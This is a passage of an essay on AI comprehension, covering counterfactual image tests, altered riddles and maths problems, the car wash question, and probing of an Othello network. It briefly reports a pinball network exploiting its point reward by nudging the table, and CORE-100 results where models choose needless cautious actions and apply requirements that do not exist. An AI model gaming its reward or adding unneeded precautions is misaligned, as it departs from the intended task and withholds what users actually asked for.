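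People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but they depend on the surroundings much less than the networks in these studies did. Someone who sees a cow on a beach may be surprised, but will still recognise it as a cow.

Sometimes the fault lies in the goal people set. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that learned to play a pinball video game better than people do. It ignored the flippers and nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch. On a real machine, shaking the table like that would probably end the player's turn. But the network's training rewarded only points in the video game, and a person who wanted only points might do the same.

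Developers have to know that a shortcut exists before they can remove it. Collecting more photographs doesn't solve the problem by itself, because most photographs of grazing cows will still show them on grass. People can't see some clues, such as the faint patterns behind many adversarial examples, and they can overlook visible ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes in their collection by hand and missed the aeroplane shortcut. They found it only when they used software to group the heatmaps by similarity.

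## Familiar pictures, riddles and sums with one detail changed

A dog almost always has four legs, so a system can answer "How many legs does this dog have?" without counting them. To test whether it counts, researchers first check that it gets an ordinary picture right. They then add a fifth leg, change nothing else, and ask again. A picture of a familiar thing with one defining detail changed is called a counterfactual image. Researchers expect a system that relies on what dogs are usually like to answer "four", so they can tell that error from a miscount.

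The same method works for riddles and school sums. In all these cases the decisive fact is in the picture or the text, unlike in the car wash question, which leaves out that the car has to be there.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures. The team then used an image generator to give 68 mammals a fifth leg and 23 birds a third, and threw out pictures in which the extra leg wasn't clear. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. For a seventh task, they drew grids of marks in a regular pattern, with one cell that broke it. The questions gave no hint of the usual answer.

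| What the models had to judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| Legs on animals with one too many | 2.12% |
| Parts of altered car and shoe logos | 6.13% |
| Stars or stripes on altered flags | 9.25% |
| Pieces in altered chess and xiangqi positions | 26.25% |
| Rows and columns of altered game boards | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions, half of them altered | 50.87% |
| Marks in the odd cell of a grid | 22.44% |
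| Average of the seven | 17.05% |

The models gave the usual answer 75.70 per cent of the time. The illusions raise the average accuracy, because a system that always gave the textbook answer would be right about the unaltered half. Without them, the average is 11.4 per cent. The expectation need not come from training, since Vo and colleagues invented the patterns in the grids and 43.45 per cent of the answers still matched the neighbouring cells.

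To test whether the models could detect a change even when they couldn't count correctly, the team asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right about every original picture but only 25.11 per cent of the altered ones, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Removing the background raised accuracy on the counting questions by 21.09 points, to 38.14 per cent, and cut the share of usual answers to 35.12 per cent. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.49 points. Both results suggest that recognising the subject prompts the usual answer, although removing the background may also make counting easier.

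Some of these tasks are hard for people too. People with limited time scored between about 45 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. But they counted the animals' legs almost perfectly after a two-second look, so miscounting them is a silly error.

### Newer models on altered pictures

Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which scored 30.72 per cent, and Grok-4, which scored 17.71. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), ByteDance's report on its own models, gives more recent scores on the same test: 21.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 28.0 for GPT-5.2, 50.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 77.4 for ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro. The test images are public, so a developer could train a model on similar ones. The top score therefore shows that a vision-language model can learn this task, but not that it would do as well on other kinds of altered picture.

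A good result on a few home-made pictures is even weaker evidence. For *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, Batra (2025) drew nine simple pictures, including a six-legged cat made of ellipses and lines, and Gemini 3 Pro got all nine right. It scored about 50 per cent on Vo and colleagues' images. A crude diagram may not look enough like a cat to prompt the usual answer of four legs, and Batra's also had "Count carefully!" written under it.

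*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of subjects and mostly small numbers, which are easy to count. It has 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered questions about the pictures by choosing from four options. Their average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the ordinary pictures to 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but got only 47.5 per cent of the altered ones right.

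People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. These scores are based on the majority verdict of 25 people per picture, so an individual would probably do a little worse. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, the text that many current models write before they answer. With reasoning on, the four models they retested gained only 3.8 points on average.

The models gave the usual number about 65 per cent of the time when something was missing from the picture, such as a dog's fourth leg, compared with 22 to 36 per cent when the picture had something extra. Accuracy also varied by subject, from about 20 per cent for altered insects and other bugs to 82 per cent for altered houses.

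This habit could be dangerous in medicine, because doctors look at scans mainly to find what is not normal. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 60.8 per cent of questions about original medical images, but only 31.5 per cent of those about altered ones. For 66.3 per cent of the altered images, it gave the answer that would normally be true. However, GPT-5 did better on altered industrial images (85.1 per cent) than on the originals (72.6 per cent).

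Some of the lowest scores come from tests that researchers made hard on purpose. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores between 17.8 and 31.3 per cent for six recent models, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But the researchers kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had already got wrong, and in two of the four categories a model had to answer four linked questions correctly to get any credit. The results show that difficult cases are still easy to find, but the scores don't measure how often a model would fail on a fresh set of altered pictures.

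### An ability that goes unused

In the test by Alzahrani and colleagues, the models gave the usual number in 77 per cent of their errors on altered pictures. If they couldn't count, their wrong answers would probably be spread over several numbers. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name in the text did not cause the errors. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. So did a warning that some pictures had been altered, but accuracy with the warning was still only 53.8 per cent.

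Worked examples help more. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) preceded each question with 16 other pictures, some ordinary and some altered, along with their correct answers. This doesn't change the model's weights. The questions were about numbers of legs, colours, the shapes of traffic signs, and the direction or position of objects. The largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had taught it only the form of the answer, it should have gained about equally on both, unless its score on ordinary pictures was already too high to rise much.

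The examples may also have made the model more likely to report something odd. Its leg-counting score rose 29.4 points on altered animals but fell 6.3 on ordinary ones. A model that had learned only to avoid the usual answer would have lost far more on ordinary animals, so most of the gain probably came from looking at the legs.

Examples help some models more than others. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini a normal animal and a five-legged one, each labelled with its leg count, and its accuracy rose only from 0.18 to 1.84 per cent. It sometimes disputed the labels. GPT-4.1 improved from 9.52 to 25.27 per cent, and to 60.81 per cent when the researchers also told it that the labels were correct and that the next animal had an unusual number of legs.

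The same team trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. The encoder processes the image before the language model uses it. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95.26 per cent of the time. The complete model did no better than chance, and answered "four" for 99.43 per cent of the five-legged animals. In this model, at least, the encoder's output contained information about the extra leg, but the model didn't use it to answer.

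A person who glances at a picture of a five-legged dog and says it has four legs knows what legs are and understands the question, but didn't look properly. The same criticism applies to a model that can count the legs once it has seen some examples. On an ability-based account, the model's understanding of pictures is still incomplete, because it is unreliable when a picture departs from the usual. But it has the concepts it needs and lacks the habit of checking.

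### The surgeon and the river

Chatbots also make mistakes on altered riddles, where poor image recognition can't be the explanation. In one old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon sees the boy and says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, people began giving chatbots a version that states that the surgeon is the boy's father and then asks who the surgeon is. GPT-4o and other leading models of the time often answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

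Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, changed the puzzle about a farmer who must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. In the usual version, he can take only one of them at a time and needs seven crossings to keep anything from being eaten. In their version, the boat has three secure, separate compartments, so he can take all three across at once. Models still tended to describe the multiple crossings from the usual version.

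The surgeon error may be a helpful response to an apparent mistake, since someone who types a famous riddle wrongly may want the famous answer. This explanation is weaker for the river puzzle, because a user is unlikely to add three secure compartments to a boat by accident. The compartments remove the reason for the seven crossings, and a model that had connected the two would not have given the old answer. Like an entry in LOOK-UP's table, that answer was produced without any connection to the reason behind it.

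A few riddles can't show how common such errors are. People share riddles that fool a chatbot, and developers can then train on them, so a later model's right answer to the same wording proves little. A fair retest needs both the original riddle and a newly altered version, to check that the answer changes when the detail that determines it changes.

### Oliver's kiwis

School sums are easier to alter in bulk. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 questions from GSM8K, a well-known collection of school maths problems. They turned the questions into templates and had a program fill in new names and numbers. In a further test, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

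In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Clauses like this lowered every model's accuracy. A small model lost the most, about 65 percentage points, and o1-preview, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, lost 17.5. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause barely helped. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were reproducing steps from their training data.

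The results don't fully support that conclusion. In a school problem, every number usually matters, so a reader may take the clause as a hint that the small kiwis don't count. The researchers did not give the questions to people, and some pupils would surely subtract five as well. The size of the drop also varied greatly between models, which fits better with the models having the skill to different degrees than with all of them lacking it.

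The results with new names and numbers are even weaker evidence. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Chance can therefore explain differences of a few points between two versions of the test. The drops caused by the irrelevant clauses are much too large to explain this way.

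Somewhat later models had a similar problem with harder mathematics. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changed competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the changed problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. The paper found models applying a familiar method without checking whether it still fitted, as also happened with the farmer's boat. But the new methods may also be harder to find, which could account for part of the loss.

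### Rare versions of common tasks

Researchers can also keep the procedure the same and make the case less common. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on ciphers that replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message, but GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. It also did better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts.

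Someone who understood the rule and applied it letter by letter would do equally well on both kinds of message. GPT-4 seems to have combined partial decoding with a guess at the likely message, much as people read bad handwriting. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that o1 was much more accurate but still did better when the answer was likely text.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. On the same problems in five obscure languages, with the documentation included in the prompt, the best result was 11.2 per cent, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 with up to five attempts and error messages after each. No model solved a problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels in any of the obscure languages.

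GitHub had 684,596 public repositories (collections of code) labelled Python and 86 labelled Befunge-98. If the models' understanding of the problems didn't depend on the language, the documentation might have been enough. But these languages are also hard by design. In one of them, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and most people who write good Python would struggle with it too. Because the languages are both rarer and harder than Python, the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to each.

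The kinds of error are more informative than the score. In Befunge-98 and Brainfuck, the two languages the models handled best, GPT-5.4 often wrote valid code that did the wrong thing. It typically recognised the general method but slipped in translating it, such as by moving one place too far. In the other three languages, 70 to 100 per cent of its programs failed before they could run. Neither kind of failure suggests that it misunderstood the problem, which it could solve in Python.

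### Clocks and puzzles for small children

Vision-language models often misread analogue clocks. On ClockBench, which tests whether they can read such clocks in many designs, people are right about 90 per cent of the time. The best model in the first round of results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3 per cent, as The Decoder reported. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a later top score of 50.1 per cent. The report contrasts that score with the gold-medal score of Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and calls the combination "jagged intelligence", meaning that a system excels at hard tasks and fails at easy ones.

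ClockBench also asked the models to work with the time, such as by adding a few hours or converting it to another time zone. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, models that had read the clock correctly almost always got this part right. The models had trouble finding the hands. Extra reasoning did not seem to help. On the leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, which appears to predate the Stanford figure, one Qwen model scored 39.4 per cent in its ordinary version and 14.4 per cent in the version trained to reason at length.

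A model can fail to locate a clock's hour hand and still understand time. But poor vision and poor understanding can be hard to separate, because knowing how clocks work helps people read them. At half past three the hour hand is midway between the 3 and the 4, so someone who thinks it points straight at the 3 has a reason to look again. A model that never uses this fact may understand clocks poorly as well as see them poorly, and the overall score doesn't separate these two causes of error.

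BabyVision tests more basic visual skills, with 388 puzzles that need very little language or knowledge. Adults average 94.1 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7, below the level of six-year-olds. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1* lists later scores of 73.7 for the company's own Seed2.1 Pro, 55.9 for GPT-5.5, 54.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. In the same table, Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest score on a test of building whole software projects. Its low puzzle score would be a poor guide to how well it understands anything given to it as text.

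A model can make a visual error even when it has processed the image correctly. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that counted characters in text perfectly up to 99 but failed to count objects in pictures once there were 50 or more. A simple readout from the visual part of the network still gave the right number, but the signal faded as it passed through the language part. The model had registered how many objects there were but could not express that quantity as a number in text.

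## Requirements nobody states, and knowledge that goes unused

Everyday questions often leave out the fact that decides the answer. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking.

An unstated requirement is a condition that a task depends on but the question does not mention, such as the car having to be at the car wash. Any errand has countless others. The engine has to start, the car wash has to be open, and the customer has to be able to pay. People mention hardly any of these, so the listener has to notice the one that matters. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, connects the car wash question to the "frame problem", which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Part of that problem is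 that a program has no general method for working out which unstated facts are relevant.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models, which had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 42 chose "walk". Wunderlich then asked each model ten times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 33 were never right, and the other 15 varied. Overall, 20 per cent of the 530 answers were right.

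The wrong answers usually cited the short distance and the fuel saved by walking, which would be good reasons to walk if the errand were buying milk. Claude Opus 4.5's answer was to "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash", although the car would still be at home. Some right answers had reasoning that was no better. The first answer from Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, was to drive, because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. Its answers in the ten later runs all repeated this argument but concluded "walk".

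Rapidata, a company that collects people's judgments, gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". Respondents had only two buttons and little reason to think for long, but carelessness is unlikely to explain all the wrong answers. If everyone who read the question properly chose "drive" and the rest pressed a button at random, the random group would have to be 57 per cent of the 10,000. Some people probably meant "walk", so the error is less silly than it looks. The trained raters who judged similar dilemmas for Li and colleagues did much better, at 96.5 per cent.

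IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some people online blamed the question for being unclear. The question doesn't specify where the car is, and walking would be right if the car were already at the car wash. But the user would then need a second car to drive there, so the choice between walking and driving suggests that the car is at home. The models also gave distance and fuel as their reasons, not that the car was already there, which weakens this defence.

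Some models have still got the question wrong, although Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says in the same article that it no longer works as a test because models have learned it from the internet. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll by the company behind Wunderlich's test, GPT-5.5 recommended walking. Grok 4.3 did the same in another Opper poll, while Claude Fable 5 recommended driving and called the question "a fun little logic trap". Each result is a single answer, and Claude Fable 5 may have recognised a famous question.

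### How distance changes the answer

To find out how much the car matters to a model's choice, Li and colleagues used seven models with public weights, which let them read the probability of each answer directly. They calculated a score,

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

which is above zero when the model favours walking. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

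If a model treated the car as a requirement, its score for the car wash would stay below zero and roughly level at every distance. None of the seven models behaved like this. Their scores for the car wash fell with distance much as those for coffee did, but were lower by a roughly constant amount.

For coffee 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4, which means odds of *e*^8.4, or about 4,400 to 1, in favour of walking. For a car wash at the same distance, it scored 4.9, or about 130 to 1. Changing the errand cut the odds by a factor of more than 30, but the model still strongly favoured walking. It first favoured driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for coffee.

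Six of the seven models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but its score also fell as the distance grew. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it favoured walking by only about 2.5 to 1, so a small shift towards driving was enough for it to get the car wash right. Li and colleagues conclude that the requirement makes driving more likely without ruling out walking.

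These scores are measured before the model writes anything, so they reflect its first inclination. GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" only once in Wunderlich's ten runs, which suggests that the first inclination can differ from the answer a user gets. People's answers might also depend on distance, since more of the 10,000 people would probably have chosen "drive" for a car wash 5 kilometres away, including those who were not thinking about the car.

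All seven models were less inclined to walk when the errand involved a car. This downward shift could come from some grasp of the requirement, or from a simple association between the words "car" and "drive". To tell these apart, we need a question that still mentions the car wash but doesn't require the car to be there.

### The same question with the requirement removed

If someone is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, walking is fine. A model that has learned to answer "drive" whenever a question mentions a car wash will still answer "drive", whereas a model that takes into account why the car is needed should change its answer. Both models would get a perfect score on a test that included only cases where the car is needed.

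Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a test of 100 everyday dilemmas, each in two versions. The versions differ by only a few words, such as "lamp" instead of "couch" when the choice depends on whether one person can carry the object. Five people judged each version, and a pair stayed in the test only if at least four agreed on the action in each version and the preferred action differed between the two. Ten models then answered every version seven times, choosing between two actions.

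The "cautious" action is the one that satisfies the requirement, such as driving to the car wash. A model's selectivity is the rate at which it chooses the cautious action when the requirement holds, minus the rate when the requirement is removed. Claude Opus 4.6 has a selectivity of 0.82 (1.00 − 0.18).

| | Cautious action, requirement holds | Cautious action, requirement removed | Selectivity |
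|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Imaginary model that always says "drive" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

A model that always says "walk" or answers at random would also score zero. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, whose score is slightly inflated because they helped choose the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the cases where the requirement held but fourth on selectivity. All ten models took needless precautions more often than they missed a requirement.

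Needless caution is a mild fault. Someone who drives to collect a lamp still gets the lamp, and the models could not answer that either option would work. But if a model chooses the cautious option in many more of these cases than people do, some of its correct answers elsewhere may come from a general preference for caution.

The missed requirements were mostly of the car wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. The models chose correctly in 73 per cent of these cases, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for other kinds of requirement, such as a shop being open. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving 46 per cent of the time on average. GPT-5.4 was right in 47 per cent of cases of the car wash type and in all the others, so its car wash error does not show a general inability to notice unstated requirements.

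When Li and colleagues stated the requirement, for example by adding that the couch was far too heavy to carry, every model chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest, rose from 80 to 97 per cent. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. The models could therefore act on a stated requirement, and their main difficulty was inferring it when it was unstated.

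General advice to think harder did little to fix this. The researchers gave four models three instructions: to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, reduced DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, as the model began to apply requirements that did not exist. Its accuracy barely changed where the requirement did exist, so an unpaired test would have missed the drop.

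The same mistake can affect grading. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers alongside a note describing the original requirement. In cases where that requirement no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. Without the note, it made no such mistakes.

### Carrying sand in a funnel

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* describes a harder test, SaliTrap, with 1,145 questions that ask for a plan or a calculation based on something impossible. In one, a user wants to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel. Each trip carries up to 8 kilograms and costs 8 yuan, and the user asks for the number of trips and the total cost, but the sand would run out of the funnel. Other users want to pay a supermarket with amusement park tokens, or to study the day after tomorrow to improve their result on an exam they have already taken.

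A model avoids the trap if it points out the problem and declines to carry on. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of 12 models and did so for 54.8 per cent of the questions. Eight models scored below 30 per cent. These figures don't show how often models miss such problems in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that had caused failures and rewrote those where a model had spotted the problem too easily. Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the four models they used for this selection. They also report no human scores, and a person might well try to solve the sand question by dividing if it came up in a maths lesson.

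The scoring is also strict. At 8 kilograms per trip, moving 300 kilograms takes 38 trips and costs 304 yuan. A helpful adviser might say that a funnel won't hold sand, but that a bucket of the same capacity would need 38 trips. The test would probably count this as a failure, because the adviser noticed the problem and did the calculation anyway. Answers that recognised the problem but still complied made up 44 per cent of GLM-5.1's total and 22 per cent of GPT-5.5's. Answers that never mention the problem are better evidence of misunderstanding, and these made up 31 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60 per cent for Doubao-Seed-2.0.

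The researchers then tested whether the models had the missing knowledge. For four models, they took the cases in which the model had noticed the problem and complied anyway, removed the numbers and the task, and asked only whether the impossible thing was feasible. The models answered correctly 90 to 97 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the wording of the task suppresses knowledge the models have.

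That is plausible, because it is well known that sand runs out of a funnel, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The team tested only cases where the model had already shown that it knew about the problem, not the answers that never mentioned it, where its knowledge was in doubt. The test also included no feasible statements for comparison, so a model that called everything impossible would have scored 100 per cent.

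The proposed remedy has the same gap. Telling the models to check first whether the tools and conditions were suitable raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9 to 57.4 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4 to 42.5 per cent. Some of that gain may be real, but the models may also have become more willing to object to any task, as DeepSeek R1 did on CORE-100.

### From 0 to 100 per cent with different instructions

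In one small experiment, changing only the instructions completely changed the answer to the car wash question. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times with each of six sets of instructions.

| Instructions before the question | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| Adviser, with four reasoning steps | 85% |
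| Adviser, with the steps and the facts | 95% |
| All of these, with some further background | 100% |

The facts included that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway, but the model still gave the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time. These facts should have been enough if the only difficulty had been that the question didn't say where the car was.

The four steps, which job applicants use to structure interview answers, were to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result. The steps don't mention cars or travel. When the model was given the steps but not the facts, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Once the model had written that the car had to get to the car wash, "drive" was the natural continuation.

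Whether the model reasons before it answers also seems to matter. For *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same four steps, and it answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When Jo put the steps inside the 60-line instructions of a job interview coaching program, accuracy fell to 0 per cent with one user profile and 30 per cent with another. The instructions told the model to lead with specifics, and Jo thinks this made it commit to an answer before it had reasoned. In a separate trial, one reply began "Short answer: Walk" and then explained that the user had to drive the car there.

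These experiments used one question and two models from the same family. The long instructions also told the model to play a job candidate, which may have distracted it. Jo did not include a version in which walking was right, so we can't tell whether the four steps made the model more selective or just more likely to say "drive". The results on CORE-100 are a reason for caution, because a similar instruction to break the goal into steps raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by less than half a point where the requirement held, even though the model was missing about half the requirements of the car wash type.

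### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Models can also fail to use a concept that they have just explained. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that did not rhyme, though it recognised this when questioned. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce the term "potemkin understanding", another comparison with a Potemkin village.

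Their definition starts from how we test people. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each relevant statement or example as valid or invalid, and the correct interpretation is *f*\*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who believes a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. A few well-chosen questions can therefore be enough to expose any human misunderstanding. The researchers call the smallest such set of questions a keystone. If a person's *f* agrees with *f*\* on the keystone, it agrees everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its *f* agrees with *f*\* on the keystone but not everywhere else.

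The researchers treated a correct definition as the initial sign that a model understood a concept. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which now have successors. The models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2 per cent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it and 40 per cent of those that asked them to edit one. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when asked whether something was an example, which the researchers reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

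A model may fail in this way because it has a consistent misconception or because its answers conflict with each other. To find out which, the researchers asked models to judge examples they had produced themselves. Contradiction was a serious problem for some models and a minor one for others. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini scored 0.03.

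*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the assumption about people is wrong. Students can memorise definitions and typical problems and pass exams without deep understanding. If so, giving a correct definition and then a bad example is a common human mistake, and it doesn't show that models misunderstand in ways no person would.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They tried larger keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct judgments about examples. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to get ten further judgments right. This supports the claim that a few right answers are poor evidence of what a model can do, but it is not evidence about people, who did not take the same test. The researchers argue from examples that a person who understood the concept would not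 make such errors.

The definition is also very strict, since a model that disagrees with *f*\* on a single example counts as having potemkin understanding, even if it made a careless slip. A poet who knows what a half-rhyme is may still misjudge a pair of words. The high error rates are therefore better evidence of a problem than the label, which would apply even to a model that made one mistake in a thousand.

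### Having knowledge and using it

Claude Sonnet 4.5 evidently had the fact it needed for the car wash question. In some of its wrong answers to Jo, it mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking. The error looks like a failure to apply what it knew about car washes. But it also suggests that the model understood the user's request less well than it understood car washes, because understanding a request for advice includes seeing what the advice is supposed to achieve.

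When Jo followed up the wrong answers with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 trials that had begun without instructions. But that question pointed to the unstated requirement, so the person who asked it deserves part of the credit. The four reasoning steps contain no such hint. A model that answers correctly after following them has found the requirement by itself, which suggests that it already had the competence but hadn't used it in its earlier answers.

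Without instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong 20 times out of 20, much like the imaginary person who keeps misapplying Newton's law. Unlike that person, a physics student who gets problems right whenever the teacher says "write down what you are trying to find" understands the law but has not yet learned to start a problem properly.

We assume that the 28.5 per cent of people who chose "walk" know what a car wash is, answered too quickly, and would laugh if someone pointed out the mistake. A model has no memory of earlier runs, so each one is another first attempt, even if failing ten times in a row can make it seem more stubborn than those people.

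As with the five-legged dogs, though, an ability that depends on the right prompt is still incomplete. Users can't be expected to supply that prompt, because the people who most need to be warned that a pharmacy may not be able to fill a prescription don't know to ask about it.

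## What is found inside the networks

If comprehension depends on internal models, a wrong answer alone can't show whether a system lacks the right model or fails to use it. Right answers can mislead too. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A move is illegal only if the column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions.

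### Reading a network and editing it

As a network processes an input, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from these numbers alone. If the probe does well on new cases, the activations contain information about that fact. But the network may not use that information, or the probe may have computed the fact from traces of the input in the activations. Researchers therefore also edit the activations to represent a different fact and check whether the network's output changes to match.

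Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did both with a small network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any opposing discs trapped between two of the player's own. A disc's colour can therefore depend on many earlier moves. The network learned to predict the next move by training on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, with no description of the board or the rules.

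The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To test whether it had memorised the games, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

A probe of the first network was wrong about whether a square was empty, black or white only 1.7 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong roughly 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network with random weights. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time, so even random weights preserve some information about the moves. A probe's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score on an untrained network.

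The team then edited the activations until the probe's output showed that a single square had changed, for example from white to black. They counted the moves the network predicted that were illegal on the altered board and the legal ones it missed. The edit cut these mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12 per position, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game could produce. Memorised games could not supply the right moves for those boards.

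A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful edit, because the probe may test for the wrong feature. Probes that used only weighted sums of the activations got more than 20 per cent of the squares on the Othello board wrong, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simple, linear representation in the same network. The earlier probes had been trained to distinguish black discs from white ones, whereas the network represented each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

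Some Othello networks have a worse model of the board. Vafa and colleagues also tested one that Li's team had trained on tournament games. It failed as soon as they forced it to continue from unusual moves, while the one trained on random games still played almost perfectly. Tournament players avoid most legal moves, so their games may contain too little information about the rules.

### From Dallas to Austin

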